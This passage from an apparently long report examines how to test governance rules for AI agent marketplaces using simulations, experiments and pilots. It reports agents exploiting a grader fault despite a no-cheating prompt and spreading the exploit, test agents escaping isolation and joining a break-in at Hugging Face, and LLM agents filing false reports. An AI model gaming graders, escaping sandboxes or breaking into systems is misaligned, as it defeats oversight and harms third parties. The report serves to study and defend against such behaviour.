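| An agent's past reports determine the weight of its next one | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| The same, with growing penalties for false reports | 1.77 | 4.47 |

The last design held up best, coming first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. It gives each agent a reputation of

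(2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

after v confirmed and f false reports, where k sets the strength of the penalty. A new agent starts at 2/3. With k = 3, an agent that has filed five reports of each kind has a reputation of 7/53, or about 0.13. If every report counted equally, its reputation would be 7/13, or about 0.54, and other agents would remain exposed to its accusations.

The design that removes unsuccessful reporters was the best of the five in all three environments when prompts explicitly told agents to abuse reports, but it did worse than random removal among chatbots with misaligned training. A researcher who tested the designs against a script that constantly filed false reports would probably have chosen it. Anticipating an abuse is therefore not enough to identify the best defence, which also depends on how often agents commit the abuse and how often honest agents make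 mistakes.

The study is a poor guide to how common such abuse is. Ye and Steinhardt deliberately trained half of each population to be misaligned, and more of this training led to more false reports. A language model also decided which agents had broken the norms.

### New models that change a market without being used

The menu of strategies can grow without any agent inventing one, because companies release new models. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), the strategy is the choice of model. Two parties each choose a language model to act for them in bargaining, negotiation or persuasion. A regulator chooses the market's rules, such as whether the models may exchange messages, to make the outcome as fair or as efficient as possible. The researchers took the payoffs from 80,100 recorded games between 13 models,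 then calculated equilibria before and after adding a model to the menu.

In one example, the regulator wants a fair bargain. The parties at first earn 0.49 and 0.50, and fairness is 1.00 on a scale where 1 is best. Then a new model is released. Under the existing rules, one party would adopt it and fairness would fall to 0.976, so the regulator switches to rules under which fairness is 0.99. Neither party uses the new model under those rules, but they now earn 0.52 and 0.46, so its release has helped one party and hurt the other.

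Shapira and colleagues made more than 50,000 such comparisons. Many releases raised one party's payoff and lowered the other's, and in up to about three in ten of these cases, neither party used the new model. After 43% to 53% of releases, the regulator's old rules were no longer the best available. When the regulator could also ban one model, a larger share of the opposing payoff shifts involved a new model that neither party used. In bargaining with a fairness goal, that share rose from 25.0% to 40.6%. A release could now change which model the regulator banned as well as which rules it chose.

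A researcher therefore can't safely leave a strategy out of a simulation just because no deployed agent uses it. Agents may avoid it only because of the current rules, and a different rule could make it worthwhile.

The comparisons describe calculated equilibria between two parties, with a regulator that knows every payoff and adjusts the rules immediately. They do not show that a release has had this effect in a real market. The 43% to 53% figure also includes every case where the best rules changed, even if keeping the old ones would have caused little loss. In the bargaining example, that loss was only 0.014.

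### How one agent's discovery spread

In a large population, one agent can discover an exploit that the others then adopt. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 472*, Clark describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems. Their prompt prohibited cheating. After about an hour they had correctly solved 37 problems, and then one agent found a fault in the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes, the agents exploited the fault to get credit for the other 34. The exploit spread through a shared library of accepted work and later through messages between agents.

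According to Clark, 9% of the agents used the exploit, another 5% hesitated before adopting it, 24% refused and raised the alarm, and 62% never noticed it. The agents that changed their minds behaved much as the switching models predict. Each solved problem left the pool, so honest work earned less once others were cheating. But those models can't explain how agents discovered the exploit, because they start from a fixed list of strategies.

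Suppose that each agent has a chance q of finding an exploit, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n agents finds it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1%, the chance that at least one agent finds the strategy is about 10% for 10 agents, 63% for 100, and almost 100% for 1,000. These figures are only a rough guide, because copies of one model may not make discoveries independently. But a small simulation can still miss a strategy that is almost certain to appear on a large platform.

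The agents that raised the alarm were also unscripted. Of the 38 agents that knew about the exploit, 24 refused to use it, so a simulation in which every informed agent cheated would have been wrong about most of them. The agents that refused couldn't stop the others because they had no way to dispute a result or remove a false proof. This was a single run, and in another the split might have been different, or the agents might not have found the exploit.

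### Where scripts and automated search are enough

Adaptive agents often find no new strategies. With the second of Garra's prompts, five of seven runs ended at or below the competitive price. In the norm-enforcement study, raising the number of agents from 16 to 64 made competition tougher but did not meaningfully change the rate of false reports.

The strategies that agents did find also belong to familiar types. People fixed prices, accused rivals falsely and cheated on tests long before AI agents did. A modeller who knows this history can write many of these strategies into a simulation, as Aiersilan and Savitt did with SWARM's threshold dancer. Such scripts can show that a rule is vulnerable, but not how many agents will exploit it.

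*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extend the list of strategies. The model received the rules of a game and a description of the opponents in the current equilibrium, then wrote a program meant to beat them. In some versions, it revised the program after seeing its score. The researchers extended the list this way 20 times.

The method was tested in 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs that people had written. Different versions of the method lost to their most difficult opponent by an average of 25 to 67 points, compared with 423 for a standard method that trains neural networks. A researcher can also read the new strategies to see what the search has found and whether it depends on a quirk of the simulation.

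However, the tests covered only rock-paper-scissors and a small form of poker. In both, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to collude. The results don't show whether the method would discover price-fixing, or false reports in a population of many agents.

### How to tell whether a menu is wide enough

No test can prove that a menu contains every relevant strategy, but a researcher can look for gaps, most directly by training a new agent against the simulated population under the new rule. Researchers do the same when they extend a menu automatically. If the new agent finds no strategy clearly better than those on the menu, the menu may be wide enough, or the search may have been too weak. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey of such methods, notes that better searches give more accurate estimates of how much an agent could gain by switching strategies.

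One way to measure the strength of a search is to hide known strategies from it and count how many it finds. In SWARM, for instance, a researcher could remove the threshold dancer and see whether the search rediscovers it. Recovering nine of ten hidden strategies, rather than two, would give the researcher some reason to trust the search when it finds nothing more. The hidden strategies should be as hard to find as those the researcher is worried about, or the test will be too easy.

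A prediction can still be right even if a profitable new strategy exists, because the deployed agents may never find it. The Q-learning sellers, for example, could have gained 17.5% on average but never found out how. The researcher therefore also needs to check whether agents that learn as the deployed ones do would find the strategy, and how much harm it would cause if they did. The harm has to be measured separately because a strategy that barely raises an agent's own payoff can still greatly harm others.

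For LLM agents, the researcher can run the deployed model with its real tools and look for behaviour that fits no scripted strategy. If none appears in n independent runs, the true rate per run could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 60 such runs, the rate could still be about 5%. If each run has ten agents and the platform has 1,000, the platform is like 100 such groups. At a rate of 5% per group, the chance that at least one group finds a new strategy is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Larger runs are therefore more informative than the same number of small ones, especially if agents can share what they find.

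All of these checks depend on the simulation including the actions that matter. If the simulation replaces a faulty grader with a perfect one, an agent can't find the fault. Before starting a search, the researcher should compare the simulation with the platform's actual tools, message channels and permissions, and use the real auditing or grading software wherever possible. The researcher should repeat the comparison when the platform adds a tool, and the search when a new model becomes available.

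## How to qualify a simulation result before acting on it

Suppose the operator of a marketplace for AI agents wants to reduce harmful jobs and is choosing between suspending agents that do harm and fining them. In a simulation with scripted agents, suspension works better. Before acting on this result, the operator should find out how much it depends on the scripts. Some checks can be done on paper, others need a few hundred simulation runs, and the last tests the rule on real agents.

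### Writing down the claim

The operator should first state whether the result is meant to predict the size of an effect, its direction, a ranking of rules, or the possibility of a failure. The claim that suspension reduces harm more than a fine does requires tests of both rules on agents that can respond to them. Predicting that suspension will cut harmful jobs by a third also requires a realistic starting level of harm. A result that can't support a prediction about size may still support one of the other kinds.

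The invariance assumption should then fit into one sentence that names both the rule and the behaviour, because a statement like "The agents are static" is too vague to dispute. For the fine, the sentence might be "Agents will accept the same jobs, and do them in the same way, after we start fining them." A developer might dispute this by pointing out that their agents check their balance before every job.

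The qualification should also state the result's other assumptions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists five kinds of validity for an organisation to consider. Besides external validity, they are content validity (whether a test covers all the relevant cases), construct validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to measure), criterion validity (whether its scores predict real outcomes) and consequential validity (what happens if people rely on it and it is wrong). Making the simulated agents adaptive does not fix a narrow strategy menu, which is a problem of content validity, or a proxy label that agents can fake, which is a problem of construct validity.

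### Blocking, excluding and charging

How much the invariance assumption matters depends on how the rule works.

| Type of rule | How it reduces harm | What scripted agents can show | What to test with adaptive agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Makes an action impossible | The loss of that action, and some side effects | Substitutes for the action |
| Excluding | Removes some agents | Which agents cross the threshold | Staying just under the threshold, or returning under a new name |
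| Charging | Changes what pays | The burden on agents that carry on as before | Nearly the whole effect on harm |

Suspension works by excluding agents, so the operator's main worry should be agents that come back. In their 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues describe research on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents per person. If owners in the marketplace also run many agents, suspending one may hardly inconvenience its owner. The operator can test how much this matters by letting each suspended agent return to the simulation in the next round with a clean record. If most of the benefit of suspension disappears, the rule needs identity checks that link agents to their owners.

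Many real rules combine several types. The system that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested on rival firms used warnings, fines and suspensions, and SWARM's Strict Governance scenario combined four rules. The operator should classify each part and also run it separately. Reputation scores and public warnings work mainly through agents' choices, so treating them like charges is safest.

### The crossed experiment

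The operator now reruns the simulation with each rule and with no rule, on agents that switch between listed strategies, on RL agents and on LLM agents. The LLM agents are the closest match if the marketplace's own agents are language models.

The simulated agents should have the same models, prompts and tools as the deployed ones. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues warn that changing a prompt's wording or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent. They suggest rewording the prompts without changing their meaning, to see whether the outcome changes. If it does, an operator whose customers write their own prompts can't rely on the result.

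A crossed experiment runs every rule with every type of agent. The figures in this table are invented and give the number of harmful jobs per 100.

| Rule (invented data) | Scripted | Switching | RL | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 30 | 34 | 36 | 26 |
| Suspension | 20 | 24 | 27 | 17 |
| Fine | 29 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

With no rule, harm ranges from 26 to 36 across the types of agent, but suspension lowers it by 9 or 10 for every type. The scripted agents got the level of harm wrong but the effect of suspension right, which is a tolerable error for someone choosing a rule.

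The fine is different. It lowers harm by 1 with scripted agents, 20 with switching agents, 18 with RL agents and 6 with LLM agents. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the rule depends on the type of agent. To see whether it affects the ranking, let a be the type of agent and calculate

D(a) = harm under the fine − harm under suspension

This gives 9 for scripted agents, −10 for switching agents, −9 for RL agents and 3 for LLM agents. The sign changes for switching and RL agents, so the scripted ranking does not hold for them. If the values had been 9, 6, 7 and 3, there would still be an interaction, but suspension would rank higher for every type, and only claims about the size of its advantage would be in doubt.

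The operator might rely most on the results for the LLM agents, where suspension leads by 3. That lead could easily be due to chance. If harm varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5, ten runs of each rule give a 95% confidence interval for that lead of about −1.7 to 7.7. By the rule of thumb used earlier, the operator would need about 45 runs of each rule for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.

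Detecting an interaction takes twice as many runs per condition as detecting a simple difference of the same size, because it involves four averages instead of two:

n = 32 × (σ/d)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and d is the change in the rule's effect from one type of agent to another. With σ and d both equal to 5, the 12 conditions need 32 runs each, or 384 in total. A change as large as the one between scripted and switching agents, where D changes by 19, would be detectable in a handful of runs. For each condition, the operator should report the number of runs, the average, the spread and the worst run, since an average can hide a run in which the marketplace collapsed. The operator should also separately count runs that failed for technical reasons.

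*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) is the closest published proposal. It recommends placing matched populations of AI agents under different rules, and testing rules in combination because one may reinforce or undermine another. Keeping the models the same isolates the effect of the rules, but the result then applies only to those models. Varying the type of agent as well shows whether the result depends on that choice. The paper also recommends measuring what a population achieves separately from whether it stays within its limits. The operator should count useful jobs as well as harmful ones, because a rule that stops all trade would otherwise get a perfect score.

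Before relying on the LLM agents, the operator can check whether they reproduce something that has already happened. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes about 16 months of work with a university's emergency planners, simulating a graduation ceremony with up to 13,000 LLM agents. The planners used the simulations to improve volunteer training and evacuation procedures, which didn't require a forecast. The paper recommends starting with scenarios that planners can compare with reality. For a marketplace, this could be an earlier change in fees. A simulation that can't reproduce the response to that change is unlikely to predict the response to the next one, although reproducing it doesn't guarantee a correct prediction.

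Ordinary runs may still miss an exploit. In 2025 Reid and colleagues argued that deliberate attacks are better than repeated ordinary runs for exploring rare failures. The operator can give a capable agent the full text of the rule and the marketplace's real tools, and instruct it to profit at others' expense. Results from these runs belong in a separate table because they show which exploits are possible, not how often they will happen.

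### Bounding the effect

An operator may not know which type of simulated agent is the best match, particularly if other companies built the deployed ones. One solution is to calculate the effect at two extremes. In the earlier notation, these are

no adaptation: Y(g₁, s₀) − Y(g₀, s₀)

full best response: Y(g₁, s\*(g₁)) − Y(g₀, s₀)

where s\*(g₁) is what agents do in equilibrium under the new rule. If there are several equilibria, the cautious choice is the worst one for the operator. The operator then introduces the rule only if both calculations favour it.

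The reasoning is simple when each agent's contribution to the outcome doesn't depend on the others. If a share λ of agents adapts fully and the rest carry on as before, the effect is

(1 − λ) × effect with no adaptation + λ × effect with full best response

This always lies between the two extremes, so the operator doesn't need to know λ. In the earlier example of careful and careless work, a harm charge of 1 has no effect on toxicity if nobody adapts and lowers it by about 0.245 if everyone does. The charge fails the strict test because it has no benefit at one extreme and reduces agents' earnings at both. If we treat switching agents in the invented table as approximating full best response, suspension passes because it prevents 10 harmful jobs per 100 at both extremes.

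When agents affect one another, the results with no adaptation and full adaptation may not bound the results in between. For example, a rule might reward agents for using a new message format when two agents can work together only if they use the same one. If a share λ of agents has adapted and agents meet at random, the share of mismatched pairs is 2λ(1 − λ). No pairs fail when none or all of the agents have adapted, but half fail when half the agents have. Running the simulation at several values of λ would reveal this problem.

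LLM agents can also fall outside the bounds because their behaviour need not lie between ignoring a rule and calculating the best response. In CoordX World, the nine less aggressive agents committed far fewer crimes under sanctions even though they could still gain from crime, so both calculations would have predicted little change.

The most serious failure occurs when agents invent strategies that the simulation left out, because a calculated best response is only the best of the strategies somebody listed. If agents respond to the harm charge by making their labels look better, true toxicity rises, even though the bounds had ruled out any increase. Calculating the bounds more precisely would not prevent this error.

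Hard limits can provide a bound that holds whatever strategies the agents adopt. If the marketplace has 50 agents and none can spend more than $100 a day, together they can't lose more than $5,000 a day. This works only if the software enforces the limit on every way agents can spend, and if new agents can't join without permission. It also covers only money, not other kinds of harm.

In their 2025 guidance, Reid and colleagues suggest a simpler adjustment, multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor that is larger when there is less reason to trust the simulation. With a factor of 3, a simulated failure rate of 4% becomes 12%. This is useful but has two weaknesses. Multiplying a simulated rate of zero still gives zero, so it is better to multiply the highest rate that the runs can't rule out. After 60 runs without a failure, that rate is about 5%, which a factor of 3 raises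 to 15%. Applying the same factor to every rule also leaves their ranking unchanged, although scripted simulations are much less reliable for charges than for blocks. The factor should therefore be larger for a fine than for removing a tool, though no factor can correct a prediction that has the wrong sign.

### A SWARM headline, rewritten

In their abstract, Aiersilan and Savitt write that making agents bear the harm they cause "collapses total welfare from a baseline of +262 down to -67" while toxicity stays the same. A reader could easily take this as a prediction about harm charges in general. A properly qualified version would be longer:

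In a simulation with scripted agents, raising the harm charge from 0 to 1 reduced the agents' total payoff from 262 to −67, averaged over five seeds. That total leaves out harm to outsiders and the money collected. Toxicity, estimated from a proxy label, stayed at 0.315 because the agents' scripts did not respond to the charge. The result therefore estimates what the charge would cost agents that keep working and trading as before, and is not evidence about whether a charge would make adaptive agents safer.

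This qualification leaves the numbers unchanged, but an operator can no longer use them as an argument against harm charges. Aiersilan and Savitt include part of it in their introduction, where they say that welfare can collapse "if agents are non-adaptive". That condition belongs in the abstract, because many readers will read only that.

### A rule designed on simulated players and tested on people

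Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, tested a rule with simulated players and then with real ones. Their game had four players and ten rounds. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three all received the same number, which was never more than 10. Players could put coins into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them.

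The rule matters most when players start with unequal amounts. Suppose one player has 10 coins, the other three have 2 each, and everyone contributes everything. The fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6. An equal split gives each player 6.4, so the richest player would have done better to keep the 10 coins. A split in proportion to contributions gives the richest player 16 and the others 3.2 each, which preserves the inequality.

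Koster and colleagues first recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate their play and votes. They then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. Finally, new groups of people played under the learned rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a further round for money. The learned rule won 66% of votes against equal division and 61% against proportional payment. It won 54.5% against a rule that rewarded players for the fraction of their own coins they contributed, but had no reliable lead when starting amounts were most unequal.

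Koster and colleagues designed another rule in the same way, but with simulated players trained to maximise their own earnings instead of imitating people. Of 736 new participants, 57% preferred the rule designed with the imitators. When starting amounts were unequal, the other rule paid mainly the three poorer players, and the richest soon stopped contributing. In the example above, losing the richest player's contribution would cut the fund from 25.6 coins to at most 9.6, leaving the poorer players worse off too. When everyone started with the same amount, the two rules were about equally popular. An operator would have had to test both types of simulated player to learn that the choice between them mattered in some conditions and not in others.

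*Deep mechanism design*, a later account of the same game, reports that when players started with equal amounts, the learned rule rewarded contributions even more generously than proportional payment. Proportional payment is ideal in that case for rational players who know the rule. The paper suggests that the extra reward helped people learn faster, since they had to discover the rule by playing. A best-response calculation would miss this benefit because it assumes that agents have already learned.

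Once trained, the imitators followed fixed rules, so the Lucas critique applies to them too. Koster and colleagues dealt with this by testing each rule on people, adding the new data and training again. An operator could do something similar with a marketplace's records. The experiment doesn't show that a rule found in a small game would work in a real economy, because the people played the same game as the simulated players. Koster and colleagues also judged rules by their popularity, which would be a poor standard for a rule against fraud if many of the voters were fraudulent agents.

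### Piloting the rule

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing: simple simulations, a realistic but isolated test environment, a limited pilot, and full use with monitoring. If the results of one stage conflict with those of the previous stage, the organisation should find out why before going further. They assume that one organisation controls every agent. In a 2026 report, they extended the advice to agents from different companies and suggested requiring members of a shared platform to take part in joint tests. The two reports share most of their authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

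Testing capable agents can be dangerous even in isolation. Törnberg describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the test. An operator therefore needs a way to stop the agents before the first realistic test, not just before the pilot.

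For the pilot, the operator should apply the rule to randomly chosen groups of agents and leave the other groups as they are. Choosing whole groups is better than choosing individual agents because agents affect those they trade with. The pilot must last long enough for agents to adapt. Reid and colleagues warn that people often supervise a pilot more closely than they will supervise the full system, which can hide problems. It helps to reduce supervision to the level planned for the full system before the pilot ends.

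The operator should write down in advance what result would stop the pilot. Suppose 10% of jobs were harmful before the pilot, and people check 200 randomly chosen jobs each week. If the rate stays at 10%, they would expect to find 20 harmful jobs a week. If the operator stops the pilot whenever they find 33 or more, the chance of a false alarm in any week is about 0.3%. If the true rate doubles to 20%, the chance of stopping in the first week is about 90%. The checkers should judge the jobs themselves rather than rely on the signals that trigger the fine, because agents may fake those signals.

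Someone must also have the power to act on the alarm. Reid and colleagues say the people overseeing agents need authority to pause work, withdraw access to tools and reverse actions that are not yet final. They also recommend adding deliberate errors to the review process to see whether anyone notices. Ending a rule may not undo its effects, as when a temporary tax permanently moved Q-learners to a different option. The operator should therefore plan how to restore the earlier state as well as how to switch off the rule.

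Monitoring has to continue after the pilot because the population of agents changes. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that is tested against a handful of rivals and six months later competes with dozens for scarce slots. They recommend updating tests regularly to match current conditions. Törnberg similarly follows the psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued in 1969 that reforms should be treated as experiments. On this view, a rule for AI agents stays open to revision, and people, not agents, decide its purpose and which risks are acceptable. To illustrate this approach, Törnberg runs MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI research agents that keeps numbered versions of its rules and a public log of decisions. Such records would let an operator connect a change in behaviour to a particular rule change, but MoltJournal has not yet produced evidence that its rules work.

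### When testing costs more than it saves

Requiring operators to do all this first could delay useful rules or prevent them altogether. Similarly, Reid and colleagues say that many AI agents never get beyond the experimental stage because risk assessors won't approve behaviour that they can't describe or guarantee. If assessors demanded the same certainty about rules, they would reject nearly all of them, and the marketplace would continue with no rule. Having no rule is also a choice, and its effects can get worse as agents learn. It should therefore face the same tests, which is another reason to include it in the crossed experiment.

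The computing itself need not cause much delay. Of the 384 runs in the example, 96 use LLM agents. At $14 a run, the highest spending limit in one of the CoordX studies, they would cost at most $1,344. Pilots take longer, and their value depends on how much damage a bad rule could do. Let p be the chance that the rule works, B its monthly benefit if it does, L the monthly damage if it backfires, and m the number of months that the damage would last. A test that always catches a bad rule saves (1 − p) × L × m on average. If it takes T months, it also costs p × B × T in lost benefits. Testing is worthwhile when

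T < (1 − p) × L × m / (p × B)

Suppose a rule has an 80% chance of working, and a bad rule does twice as much damage each month as a good one does good. If the operator can notice and undo the damage within a month, a test justifies a delay of at most half a month. If the damage would last two years, it justifies a delay of up to a year. These limits are too generous because real tests miss some bad rules, and the operator will have to guess the chance that a rule will work. But the ease of reversing a rule should still count for a lot, because the justified delay grows in proportion to how long the damage would last.

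Before imposing a small fee that it can refund, an operator needs a written claim, a quick check of whether any agent would gain by switching strategy, and a short pilot. The full crossed experiment and a serious attempt to exploit the rule are justified when the rule would permanently expel agents or make them forfeit large deposits. Reid and colleagues (2026) similarly accept a higher failure rate and fewer controls when the possible harm is minor, and call for more and stronger controls when the stakes are high.

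When harm is already happening, the operator can impose a temporary limit before the tests are complete, such as a cap on transaction size or a delay before transactions become final. The direct effect of such a limit depends less on how agents respond than that of a fine, and the operator can remove it later. The limit may block some useful trade, so it should have an end date by which the operator either tests a better rule or decides to renew the limit.
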